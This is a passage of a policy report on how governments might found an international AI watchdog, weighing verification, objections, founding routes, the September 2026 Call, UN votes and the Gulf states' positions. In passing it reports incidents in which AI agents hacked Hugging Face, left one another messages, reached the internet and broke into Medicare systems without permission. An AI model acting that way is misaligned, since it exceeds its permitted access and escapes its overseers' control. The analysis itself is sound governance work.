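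The model leaves out time. If inspectors check once a month, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of finding the breach, they need six months to have a better than 25 per cent chance of finding it. A large data centre could finish a forbidden training run within two weeks. The model also treats the state as a single player that knows the odds, but leaders may misjudge them, and a company may cheat without telling its government. A state can also leave the agreement openly, as North Korea left the NPT. Nobody knows the actual gains and losses, so governments cannot use the calculation to work out how good their inspections need to be.

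Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that nuclear history supports mutual inspection. He says Washington and Moscow built the IAEA because they decided that "mutual visibility was preferable to mutual opacity". This overstates the Agency's role, since it has never had the right to inspect either country's nuclear weapons. The superpowers watched each other's arsenals mainly by satellite and, from the late 1980s, through inspections under bilateral treaties. Those treaties, which needed no world body, are a better precedent for restraint between the United States and China.

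Companies can also hold back without verification. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed some of its frontier training to repair its own security, without a guarantee that its competitors would do the same. But a lasting limit on what a company may build would be a much greater sacrifice than that delay.

### Countries that cannot test models

Accascina asks why two countries, the United Kingdom and the United States, should have safety assurance that the other 191 lack. He exaggerates a little, since about ten other countries have similar institutes, but having an institute does not guarantee access to the models. He proposes that the UN start with a small permanent testing unit, using its existing International Computing Centre, and invite companies to extend their existing voluntary agreements with the UK and US to this unit. He thinks companies would benefit because one international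 test could reassure many markets and spare them a different deal with each government.

The argument for a watchdog is stronger for countries that depend on American models but have no influence over American decisions. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after reports that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Accascina notes that the government then let about a hundred American institutions use the more capable model. A UN testing unit could not have reversed either decision, but it could have given other governments an independent assessment of the danger.

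Nick Moës, head of the research organisation The Future Society, says that rules in California and the European Union force companies to adapt their models worldwide, which suggests that small countries are already protected. Training costs so much that companies will not build a separate version for each place, according to El Cronista's *UN*. This argument is only partly convincing, because a company can cheaply change a finished model's safeguards and offer different versions in different countries. A small state also could not learn from foreign rules whether a model worked safely in its own language or hospitals.

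The weakness of Accascina's unit is that a company could still refuse to take part, as it can in Britain. The unit would also compete for scarce experts. When Australia announced its own plans for testing AI, Prins Ralson of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Sharing experts is one reason to have an international body, but the body would need to pay them well enough to keep them.

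### Objections to any international watchdog

AI companies might capture the watchdog. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use "AI safety" as a defence against regulators. It compares this with early file-sharing networks, whose developers designed their software to get round copyright law. A company could help write weak international standards and then cite its compliance with them as proof that governments need no stricter laws.

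The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how a company can influence an outside review by limiting its scope, even if the reviewers are honest and do good work. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents had started leaving one another messages in May and had reached the internet later that month.

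A watchdog could set its own questions and take its funding from governments. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, whose proposals Biometric Update summarises, would also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. The watchdog would still need the companies' expertise under these rules. But companies now examine themselves or choose who examines them, so the danger of capture is more a reason to make a watchdog independent than to do without one.

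Great powers might capture an AI watchdog. India's Homi Bhabha made this complaint about the IAEA, and its drafters did give themselves seats on the Board. No voting rule entirely removes the conflict between limiting the great powers' control and securing their cooperation. If an AI watchdog spread its votes more widely, the United States and China might refuse to admit its inspectors. If each had a veto, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, smaller members would pay for a body that could inspect them but not the two leaders.

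A stronger watchdog could also be dangerous. A body that decides who may train the most capable models also decides who gets the power they bring, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments might misuse the surveillance needed to enforce a halt. Even controlling who may use advanced AI means collecting sensitive data, such as people's nationality and employer. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, wants citizens' assemblies and a UN parliamentary assembly to have a say in global rules for AI, but such assemblies seem unlikely to be able to stop an abuse in an emergency. Giving the watchdog few powers and keeping the people who inspect separate from those who punish would be a more practical protection. The risk of abuse is therefore a strong objection to an authority that could halt AI development worldwide, but a very weak one to an office that collects incident reports.

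Inspections could also expose secrets, which is partly why Trager and colleagues would leave them mainly to national regulators. Some of those secrets are dangerous as well as valuable, since a report describing how a model broke into a network could teach someone else to do the same.

AI companies' concern for secrecy does not rule out outside inspection. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). However, an American company might accept an Australian expert but refuse a Chinese one. Secrecy is therefore a much greater obstacle to a watchdog that sends inspectors between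 rival powers than to one that relies on each country's own testers.

### Objections to founding a watchdog now

Governments do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, or on which danger matters most. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, used to think that horror scenarios about losing control of AI drew attention away from existing harms. In an earlier AlgorithmWatch statement, he called that risk "extremely unrealistic". Others think a watchdog would do too little. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

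The events of 2026 have narrowed this disagreement. The UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. But governments can cooperate without first agreeing on what the danger is. They could agree to report every case in which an agent enters a system without permission, whether they see such cases as steps towards catastrophe or as ordinary negligence. They would need much more agreement to decide when to stop a training run.

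When the September 2026 Call appeared, Spielkamp welcomed the wish to avert danger but said that politicians were losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He argued that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on undisturbed. The European Union and the US government could act immediately, he said, by enforcing existing EU law and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. The Swiss financial news site cash.ch reported his remarks.

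He is right about the delay. The Call creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. The IAEA's Statute took effect three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed the Agency. At that speed, if governments began negotiating a treaty at the end of 2026, it would take effect in 2030. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warns that even an established regulator may struggle to keep its rules up to date if they depend on the features of particular models. It recommends regulating the large companies that build frontier AI instead, as American law does with financial and insurance companies.

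Supporters of a watchdog can use that recommendation themselves. A treaty could, for example, require companies to report incidents and protect their models from theft, and leave technical thresholds to experts who can change them without a new treaty. Accascina's testing unit would not need a treaty. A long negotiation is also a reason to begin early, provided governments do not use it as an excuse to do nothing else.

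The Medicare breach partly tests Spielkamp's claim that existing law is enough. Australian law already forbids breaking into computers, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken it. Several Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted. In November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age. His government accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This suggests that ministers doubted whether the old law covered an agent that nobody had told to break in, though no court has decided the point.

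European law has gaps too. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. This uncertainty is a reason to try enforcement, as Spielkamp wants, because it can settle such questions.

Australia has largely followed the route he prefers. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could fine companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so national action will also take time, though probably much less than a treaty. But an Australian regulator cannot enter a laboratory in California, and neither liability nor prison for executives would restrain a government that was building dangerous AI itself. Liability also applies only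 after the damage is done, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic. Enforcing existing law now is therefore a good first step, and it does not rule out founding a watchdog later.

The other obstacle is American opposition. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista. Most leading developers are American, so a watchdog without the United States would have few companies to inspect. Its members might also hold back their own developers while the strongest competitors remained free of its rules.

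Washington does accept some oversight, however. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would test frontier models before their release, according to Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026). It wants to keep control of the tests. Other countries could still set conditions for companies that want to sell or train models on their territory. The Australian committee, for example, recommended that security agencies receive early access to new models in return for permission to train in Australia. A group of such countries could start a modest watchdog without the United States, but it would see only what American companies chose to show in exchange for permission to sell or train there.

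### Objections to copying the IAEA

Some critics would accept a watchdog as long as it did not resemble the nuclear one. They can argue that people can copy software and that AI can cause harm at any stage from development to use. Data & Society, an American research institute, made the second point when it objected that the US plan to test frontier models in a laboratory covered only "a single point of intervention". An international inspectorate that looked only at frontier training would have the same limitation.

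The 2026 incidents support this criticism. Biometric Update observes that the risk from an agent depends on its passwords, tools and network connections as well as on the model. An inspector could have counted every chip in OpenAI's data centres without learning that the company's agents could reach the internet. Chip inspections would still be necessary if states agreed to limit training, because that agreement would concern chips.

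Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has proposed a UN convention. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, as a model for technical standards, and the IAEA as a model for verification. He would begin with comparable testing methods and reports of incidents across borders.

Aviation offers another precedent for dealing with incidents. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft may take part. A similar rule for AI would have let Australia investigate the Medicare breach with American participation and a right to OpenAI's records, rather than wait to be notified by email.

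## How governments could found such a body, and where they stand

Governments could found an AI watchdog in four main ways. The UN General Assembly could create one by vote, or states could negotiate a treaty open to every country. A smaller coalition could start without the great powers, or the United States and China could make a deal that other countries later join. The route largely determines what inspectors may do, because they can enter a data centre only if the state where it is located has agreed.

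### A decision by the General Assembly

A UN General Assembly resolution is the simplest route, because the UN Charter allows the Assembly to set up new bodies by a vote and no parliament has to ratify the result. A majority of those voting yes or no is usually enough, although the Charter requires two-thirds for important questions, including the budget. Each of the 193 members has one vote, so middle powers can win without the great powers if they draft a text that poorer countries also want.

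Most Assembly resolutions, however, are only recommendations to states. The Assembly can create an office and pay its staff, but it cannot oblige a government to admit them, for instance to inspect a data centre. A watchdog founded this way could still collect incident reports, publish testing methods or test models that companies handed over voluntarily, as Accascina proposes.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is an example of this route. World leaders agreed on the idea in September 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. It set up both the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security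 Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. Iraq also warned other delegations not to mistake this for giving up the bloc's main demand, a real role for developing countries in making the rules.

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost it by 117 to 2, as AP (2026) reported. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might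 influence.

So the Assembly can found an AI institution over American objections. The panel's main job is to summarise existing research in an annual report, which it can do without help from the US government. But a watchdog would need access to companies and data centres, most of them American. It would also need money, and the Trump administration has already made deep cuts in US funding for the UN, where the United States is assessed for 22 per cent of the regular budget.

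### A negotiated treaty

A treaty can give inspectors legal rights that a resolution cannot. States negotiate the text, sign it and then ratify it, usually with their parliaments' consent. A treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, so even one with strong powers may not cover the countries that matter most.

The best precedent for AI is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it allows international inspectors into private companies. Diplomats in Geneva worked on it for more than a decade. In March 1992, with the talks stuck, Australia proposed a complete compromise text, which helped the negotiators finish that year. The convention took effect in April 1997. Its inspectors checked the destruction of the stockpiles members had declared, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants that handle substances that could be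 made into weapons.

To attract members, the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. American chemical companies, fearing for their exports, urged the Senate to approve it, and the Senate did so five days before the treaty took effect. A similar clause in an AI treaty might turn some American AI companies into supporters if the members were customers the companies could not afford to lose.

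However, the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Australia was able to rescue the negotiations because the governments that mattered most wanted them to succeed. Middle powers could draft an AI treaty and host the talks, but the United States opposes global governance of AI, and a good draft is unlikely to change its position.

The convention also shows that governments may be reluctant to use the powers they create. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. In almost thirty years, no member has demanded one. An accusation can damage relations whether or not the inspectors find anything, and the accused state may make an accusation of its own. A treaty that relied on such inspections to find hidden data centres could therefore be weaker than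 it appeared.

### A coalition that starts without the great powers

Canada, Norway and Austria led a coalition of this kind against anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Earlier talks had required consensus, so states that wanted to keep their mines could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final talks in Oslo, where the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

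The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the mine ban treaty. Even so, members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in these weapons has almost ended. The ban also influenced some non-members for a time. The United States, for example, followed many of its terms for years, though it supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024. Of the Gulf states, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar belong to the treaty, and Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the UAE do not.

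The treaty worked without the great powers because each member had its own mines to destroy. A similar coalition for AI would have much less to act on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its database of large AI systems, and China about 15 per cent. The database covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so these shares are rough. They suggest that a coalition without either country could inspect about a tenth of the world's largest AI systems, and probably few of the companies that train frontier models.

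The landmine treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, because they wanted mines for defence against Russia. Eight months after leaving, Finland launched the September 2026 Call with Norway, and Estonia and Latvia signed it. Leaving the treaty and supporting the Call are compatible, but the withdrawals show how hard it is to keep a promise of restraint when a dangerous neighbour has not made it. An AI coalition that limited its own developers would face the same difficulty, while one that only tested models and collected incident reports would require less of its members and might last longer.

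Supporters of acting first answer that a small group can draw others in. Trager and colleagues propose that the founders ban imports of AI products from countries that fail to meet their standards. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a signatory of the Call, argued more generally at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers must act together because countries left out of decisions end up being exploited by those that make them.

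The coalition's best means of pressure would be to make market access conditional. Members could require any company selling AI services to their citizens to report serious incidents and let an independent institute test its models. These conditions would reach companies based in California without sending an inspector there. They would work best with the European Union on board, because a company can do without a small market. Even the EU cannot count on companies to comply. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back some AI products from Europe and blamed its rules. In 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American companies, so members might face tariffs for enforcing their conditions.

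A coalition could also use the chip supply chain as leverage. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. In principle, this gives the Dutch government more influence over frontier AI than most signatories have. But ASML depends on American parts and technology, and using its machines to threaten American AI companies would be a much bigger step than signing an appeal. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which also control parts of the chain, did not sign.

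The objection that a body without the United States and China would inspect little is therefore correct about frontier training. It is weaker against a body that investigates incidents in its members' own countries, or tests the models that companies want to sell there. Such a body could also inspect data centres in member countries, even those used by American companies.

Founding a small organisation is easier than giving it work to do. In May 2025 eight countries, none of them a great power, signed the charter of the Global Water Organization in Riyadh. Three were Gulf states: Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. A year later the organisation had rules, a budget system and a four-year strategy, but was still preparing for the first meeting of its General Assembly (Global Water Organization, 2026). It shares knowledge and helps with finance, which is much less controversial than inspecting AI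 would be.

### A deal between the United States and China that others join

The NPT grew out of a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals. Ireland had promoted the idea at the UN and won a unanimous General Assembly resolution in 1961, but serious progress depended on the two superpowers. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

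Drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty put no binding duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for such a duty and for firmer rights to civil nuclear technology, and they got both. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. China and France did not join until 1992, and India never has.

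Middle powers had the most influence after the superpowers had agreed on a draft treaty but before enough other countries had signed it. The superpowers needed those signatures because the treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They made modest concessions, including a promise to disarm that remains largely unfulfilled, and would not have made even that promise without organised pressure.

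If the United States and China agreed to limit their own frontier training, they would need less from other countries. They would mainly need to stop companies from moving the work elsewhere. States with large data centres could then bargain for seats on the governing body or access to its test results. They would have to do so early, because they might simply lose their supply of chips if they refused to join later.

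So far the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI but not to limit it. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it a "narrow" deal on incidents. Regularly telling each other about incidents could build some trust, but neither country has accepted inspectors.

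The two powers could also each lead a separate group. Recent experience suggests that most Gulf states would quickly join one led by Washington. In January 2026, five of the six were among the 26 founding members of Trump's Board of Peace, an American-led body first planned to oversee Gaza's ceasefire and rebuilding. The list in Geo News' *Pakistan among 26 countries named founding members* (2026) omits Oman, as well as France, Germany and the United Kingdom. For the Gulf states, founding a body that a friendly great power opposed would be a much bigger step than joining one it wanted.

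### The September 2026 Call

The Call appeared on 21 September, at the start of a week in which AI was a major topic at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

The President of the Republic of Finland published the text with three demands:

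1. **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **UN member states** should build on existing international mechanisms and explore an institution for standards, verification and emergency meetings.

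Governments could meet much of the first two demands through national laws and cooperation between AI security institutes. The third demand is directed at "UN member states", not the UN itself, so it leaves all four founding routes open. Member states could meet it by creating an institution through either a separate treaty or an Assembly resolution.

The 22 launch signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. They were:

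- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway;
- **the rest of Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain, as well as the European Commission;
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the UAE;
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa;
- **elsewhere:** Australia and Canada.

The list of signatories extends well beyond the usual Western allies, but it includes none of the five permanent members of the Security Council, nor India, Japan or Brazil. Heads of state or government signed for every country except Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE, whose foreign ministers signed. A foreign minister's signature represents the government, and the UAE's foreign minister, Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also deputy prime minister.

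Leaders of other countries could still sign the statement after the launch. The UAE's state news agency, WAM (2026), reported that Guterres, in his welcome, used almost the same words as the statement to urge member states to explore the institution. He also encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel. His support helps put the idea on the agenda, but signatories still have to decide who will draft a text and which of them will pay for the work.

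### The Security Council debate

Two days later, on 23 September, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for international peace.

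The Security Council is the only UN body that could order all member states to accept inspections, as it ordered Iraq to do in 1991. Any permanent member can veto such an order, and judging by the debate, the United States almost certainly would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China took the opposite side. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. He said the other approach would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). China risked little by saying this, because it is easy to support international limits while the United States is blocking them. A better test of its support would be whether it let foreign inspectors into its data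 centres.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Getting from proposal to signature took twelve months, compared with almost three years for the IAEA.

Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela are among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). The Asian countries include Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports that Ali Amer Al Shidhani, Oman's undersecretary for communications and information technology, signed for his country.

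The agreement creates an independent organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims could cover almost anything from training courses to safety standards, but they give no one the right to inspect a Chinese company, so WAICO is not a watchdog. Its members could add inspection powers later, as the IAEA's members did, but China would have to accept inspections, which it has so far had no reason to want.

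Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of developing countries, while Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who thought WAICO could become a leading global AI institution. Two months later Tokayev signed the Call. Kazakhstan was also a founding member of the Board of Peace, so a middle power can evidently belong to groups led by China, the United States and Europe at once. Doing so keeps its options open with few drawbacks, at least until one group demands something that another forbids.

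A separate Chinese organisation could still make a single watchdog harder to found. Governments have few diplomats who understand AI, and a country that already belongs to WAICO may see less need for a second body. But WAICO also gives China a place to explain any agreement with Washington to its partners and persuade them to join.

### The Global Dialogue and the November vote

The UN's Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. The scientific panel released a preliminary report there that called for urgent guardrails and covered AI's opportunities as well as harm to children, human rights violations and damage to democratic institutions. Guterres announced four measures, none of which would involve inspecting frontier models. They are a fund, a network for training and research, a child safety pledge and an initiative on AI's effect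 on the environment, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

In November Russia put forward an Assembly resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The text affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, called for wider access to the technology for developing countries, and warned against a few companies and states monopolising it. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes all UN members, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russia's UN mission gave the date as 24 November, according to the Russian site 72news.ru (2026).

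The number of abstentions, which doesn't affect the result, is less certain. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) and several other Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution from the same meeting, so it may have confused the two figures.

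The opponents objected for different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it broke with an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Norway, which had launched the Call only two months earlier, voted against it.

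Mexico voted in favour but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a defeat for Western countries that were trying to delay important decisions.

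The vote was a poor measure of support for a watchdog because the draft did not propose one. Some of the countries that most want an international institution opposed the draft, and Russia, which sponsored it, has shown no wish to be inspected. Russia also kept military AI out of the text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that Russia had joined the United States in opposing two Assembly resolutions on military AI in November 2025.

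Even so, the vote shows how far agreement on AI has broken down at the UN:

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Adopted by consensus |
| February 2026 | Approval of the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian resolution on the panel and Dialogue, in committee | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions |

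The American change of course is striking, even though the texts differ and many governments would have distrusted any Russian draft in 2026. In 2024 the United States led a resolution that more than 120 countries backed, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution On Artificial Intelligence*. The American ambassador said then that she hoped the negotiations would be a model for AI talks in other forums.

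A resolution to found a watchdog would probably need a wider majority than the 79 votes to 57 that Russia obtained. The Assembly might require two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, because the new body would draw on the UN budget. If so, and if the same 57 countries voted against, supporters would need 114 votes, or 35 more than Russia had. Qatar already voted for the Russian draft, so the other Gulf states could supply at most five of those 35. A bloc of middle powers could do more by drafting a text that both the EU and most developing countries could accept, which would turn opponents into supporters.

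The full Assembly was due to vote on the Russian draft in December. All UN members also sit in the committee, so a text that passes there normally passes in the full Assembly. The vote will give governments another chance to state their positions, but it will not create new inspection powers.

### How the six Gulf states have signed and voted

The six Gulf states have followed different paths in 2026, as the published lists and reports show:

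| State | September 2026 Call, launch list | WAICO, founding agreement | Russian resolution, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Signed | Not named in reports | Vote not reported |
| Kuwait | Not on the list | Not named in reports | Vote not reported |
| Oman | Not on the list | Signed | Vote not reported |
| Qatar | Not on the list | Not named in reports | In favour |
| Saudi Arabia | Not on the list | Not named in reports | Vote not reported |
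| UAE | Signed | Not named in reports | Vote not reported |

The entries for the Call come from the text its signatories published. Those for WAICO are less complete because Xinhua and Arab48 name only some of the 29 founders, which may include other Gulf states. Oman's membership is certain, since Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) also reports it. The Russian site Nakanune.ru (2026), citing the state news agency TASS, reports Qatar's vote but lists only a few of the 79 supporters. The other five Gulf states may have voted for or against, abstained or been absent.

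The earlier Assembly decisions show even less about how the six Gulf states differ. The Assembly founded the panel by consensus in August 2025, so there was no roll call. In the February 2026 vote on the panel's members, none of the six voted against or abstained. Each either voted in favour or was among the 72 of the 193 UN members that took no part.

Of the Gulf states, only Bahrain and the UAE have endorsed the idea of an international institution that would help with verification. Oman has chosen a Chinese-led organisation without inspection powers, and Qatar has voted for a larger UN role in discussing AI. A government can hold more than one of these positions, as Kazakhstan does. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia are on neither list, but this is weak evidence about their views, because a government may not sign an appeal for reasons of timing or diplomacy.

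The two signatures on the Call make it harder for Bahrain and the UAE to reject inspections in principle if negotiations begin, but they don't commit either country to admitting inspectors.

### The next Secretary-General

The UN must also replace Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. The Secretary-General cannot found a watchdog but can do much to prepare for one, as Guterres showed. He convened the advisory body of 2023, selected the scientific panel and repeatedly put AI on governments' agendas. Hickok and colleagues consider building on his AI initiatives a key task for his successor.

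Two of the candidates for UN Secretary-General have a connection with the subject. Rafael Grossi runs the IAEA and knows firsthand how an inspectorate depends on governments. Lana Nusseibeh is a diplomat from the UAE, which signed the Call. She entered the race on 21 October, almost eleven months after Grossi, according to Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026).

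The Security Council chooses a candidate, whom the General Assembly must then approve. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council tests support in secret straw polls, in which members encourage or discourage each candidate. By early December it had held ten without finding a winner. Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* gives these results for the latest one:

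| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, UAE | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grossi's chances looked poor. The ballots were secret, so nobody can say whether he had lost support over his handling of Iran's nuclear programme. Nusseibeh had gained support since 20 November, when three permanent members had discouraged her, but she was still one vote short of nine and faced a possible veto. Human rights groups opposed her because of accusations that the UAE had supplied money and arms to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies this, and Nusseibeh promised to make ending the war a priority.

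If Nusseibeh won, the UAE would not control the UN's AI policy, because the Charter forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government. Her nationality might even hurt any UAE bid to host the watchdog, since rivals could accuse her of favouring her own country. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group thought most diplomats were focusing on her and Grynspan, but that the Council might fail to agree before the end of the year. Some diplomats expected a senior UN official to act as caretaker in that case. A caretaker would have little authority to press governments for a new institution, so the signatories of the Call would have to begin the work themselves.

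## What the Gulf states could contribute and what limits them

An AI watchdog would need data centres to inspect, funding, and governments that can talk to both Washington and Beijing. The six Gulf states have some of each, but the amounts vary widely between them, and those with the most computing power depend on the United States for their chips.

| State | AI computing | Buying advanced American chips | Other sources of influence |
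|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Amazon data centres, one damaged in March 2026 | Licence needed | Seat on the UN Security Council until the end of 2027 |
| Kuwait | Planned Microsoft data centres | Licence needed | A large state investment fund |
| Oman | No site of frontier size announced | Licence needed | A state fund's stake in xAI, membership of China's AI organisation |
| Qatar | A $20 billion joint venture, announced in December 2025 | Licence needed | A stake in Anthropic, membership of the US-led Pax Silica pact |
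| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state company that aims for 6.6 gigawatts | Licence needed | The largest Arab economy and the only Gulf member of the G20 |
| UAE | A planned 5-gigawatt campus | No licence for the government and approved companies | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, membership of Pax Silica |

### Data centres worth inspecting

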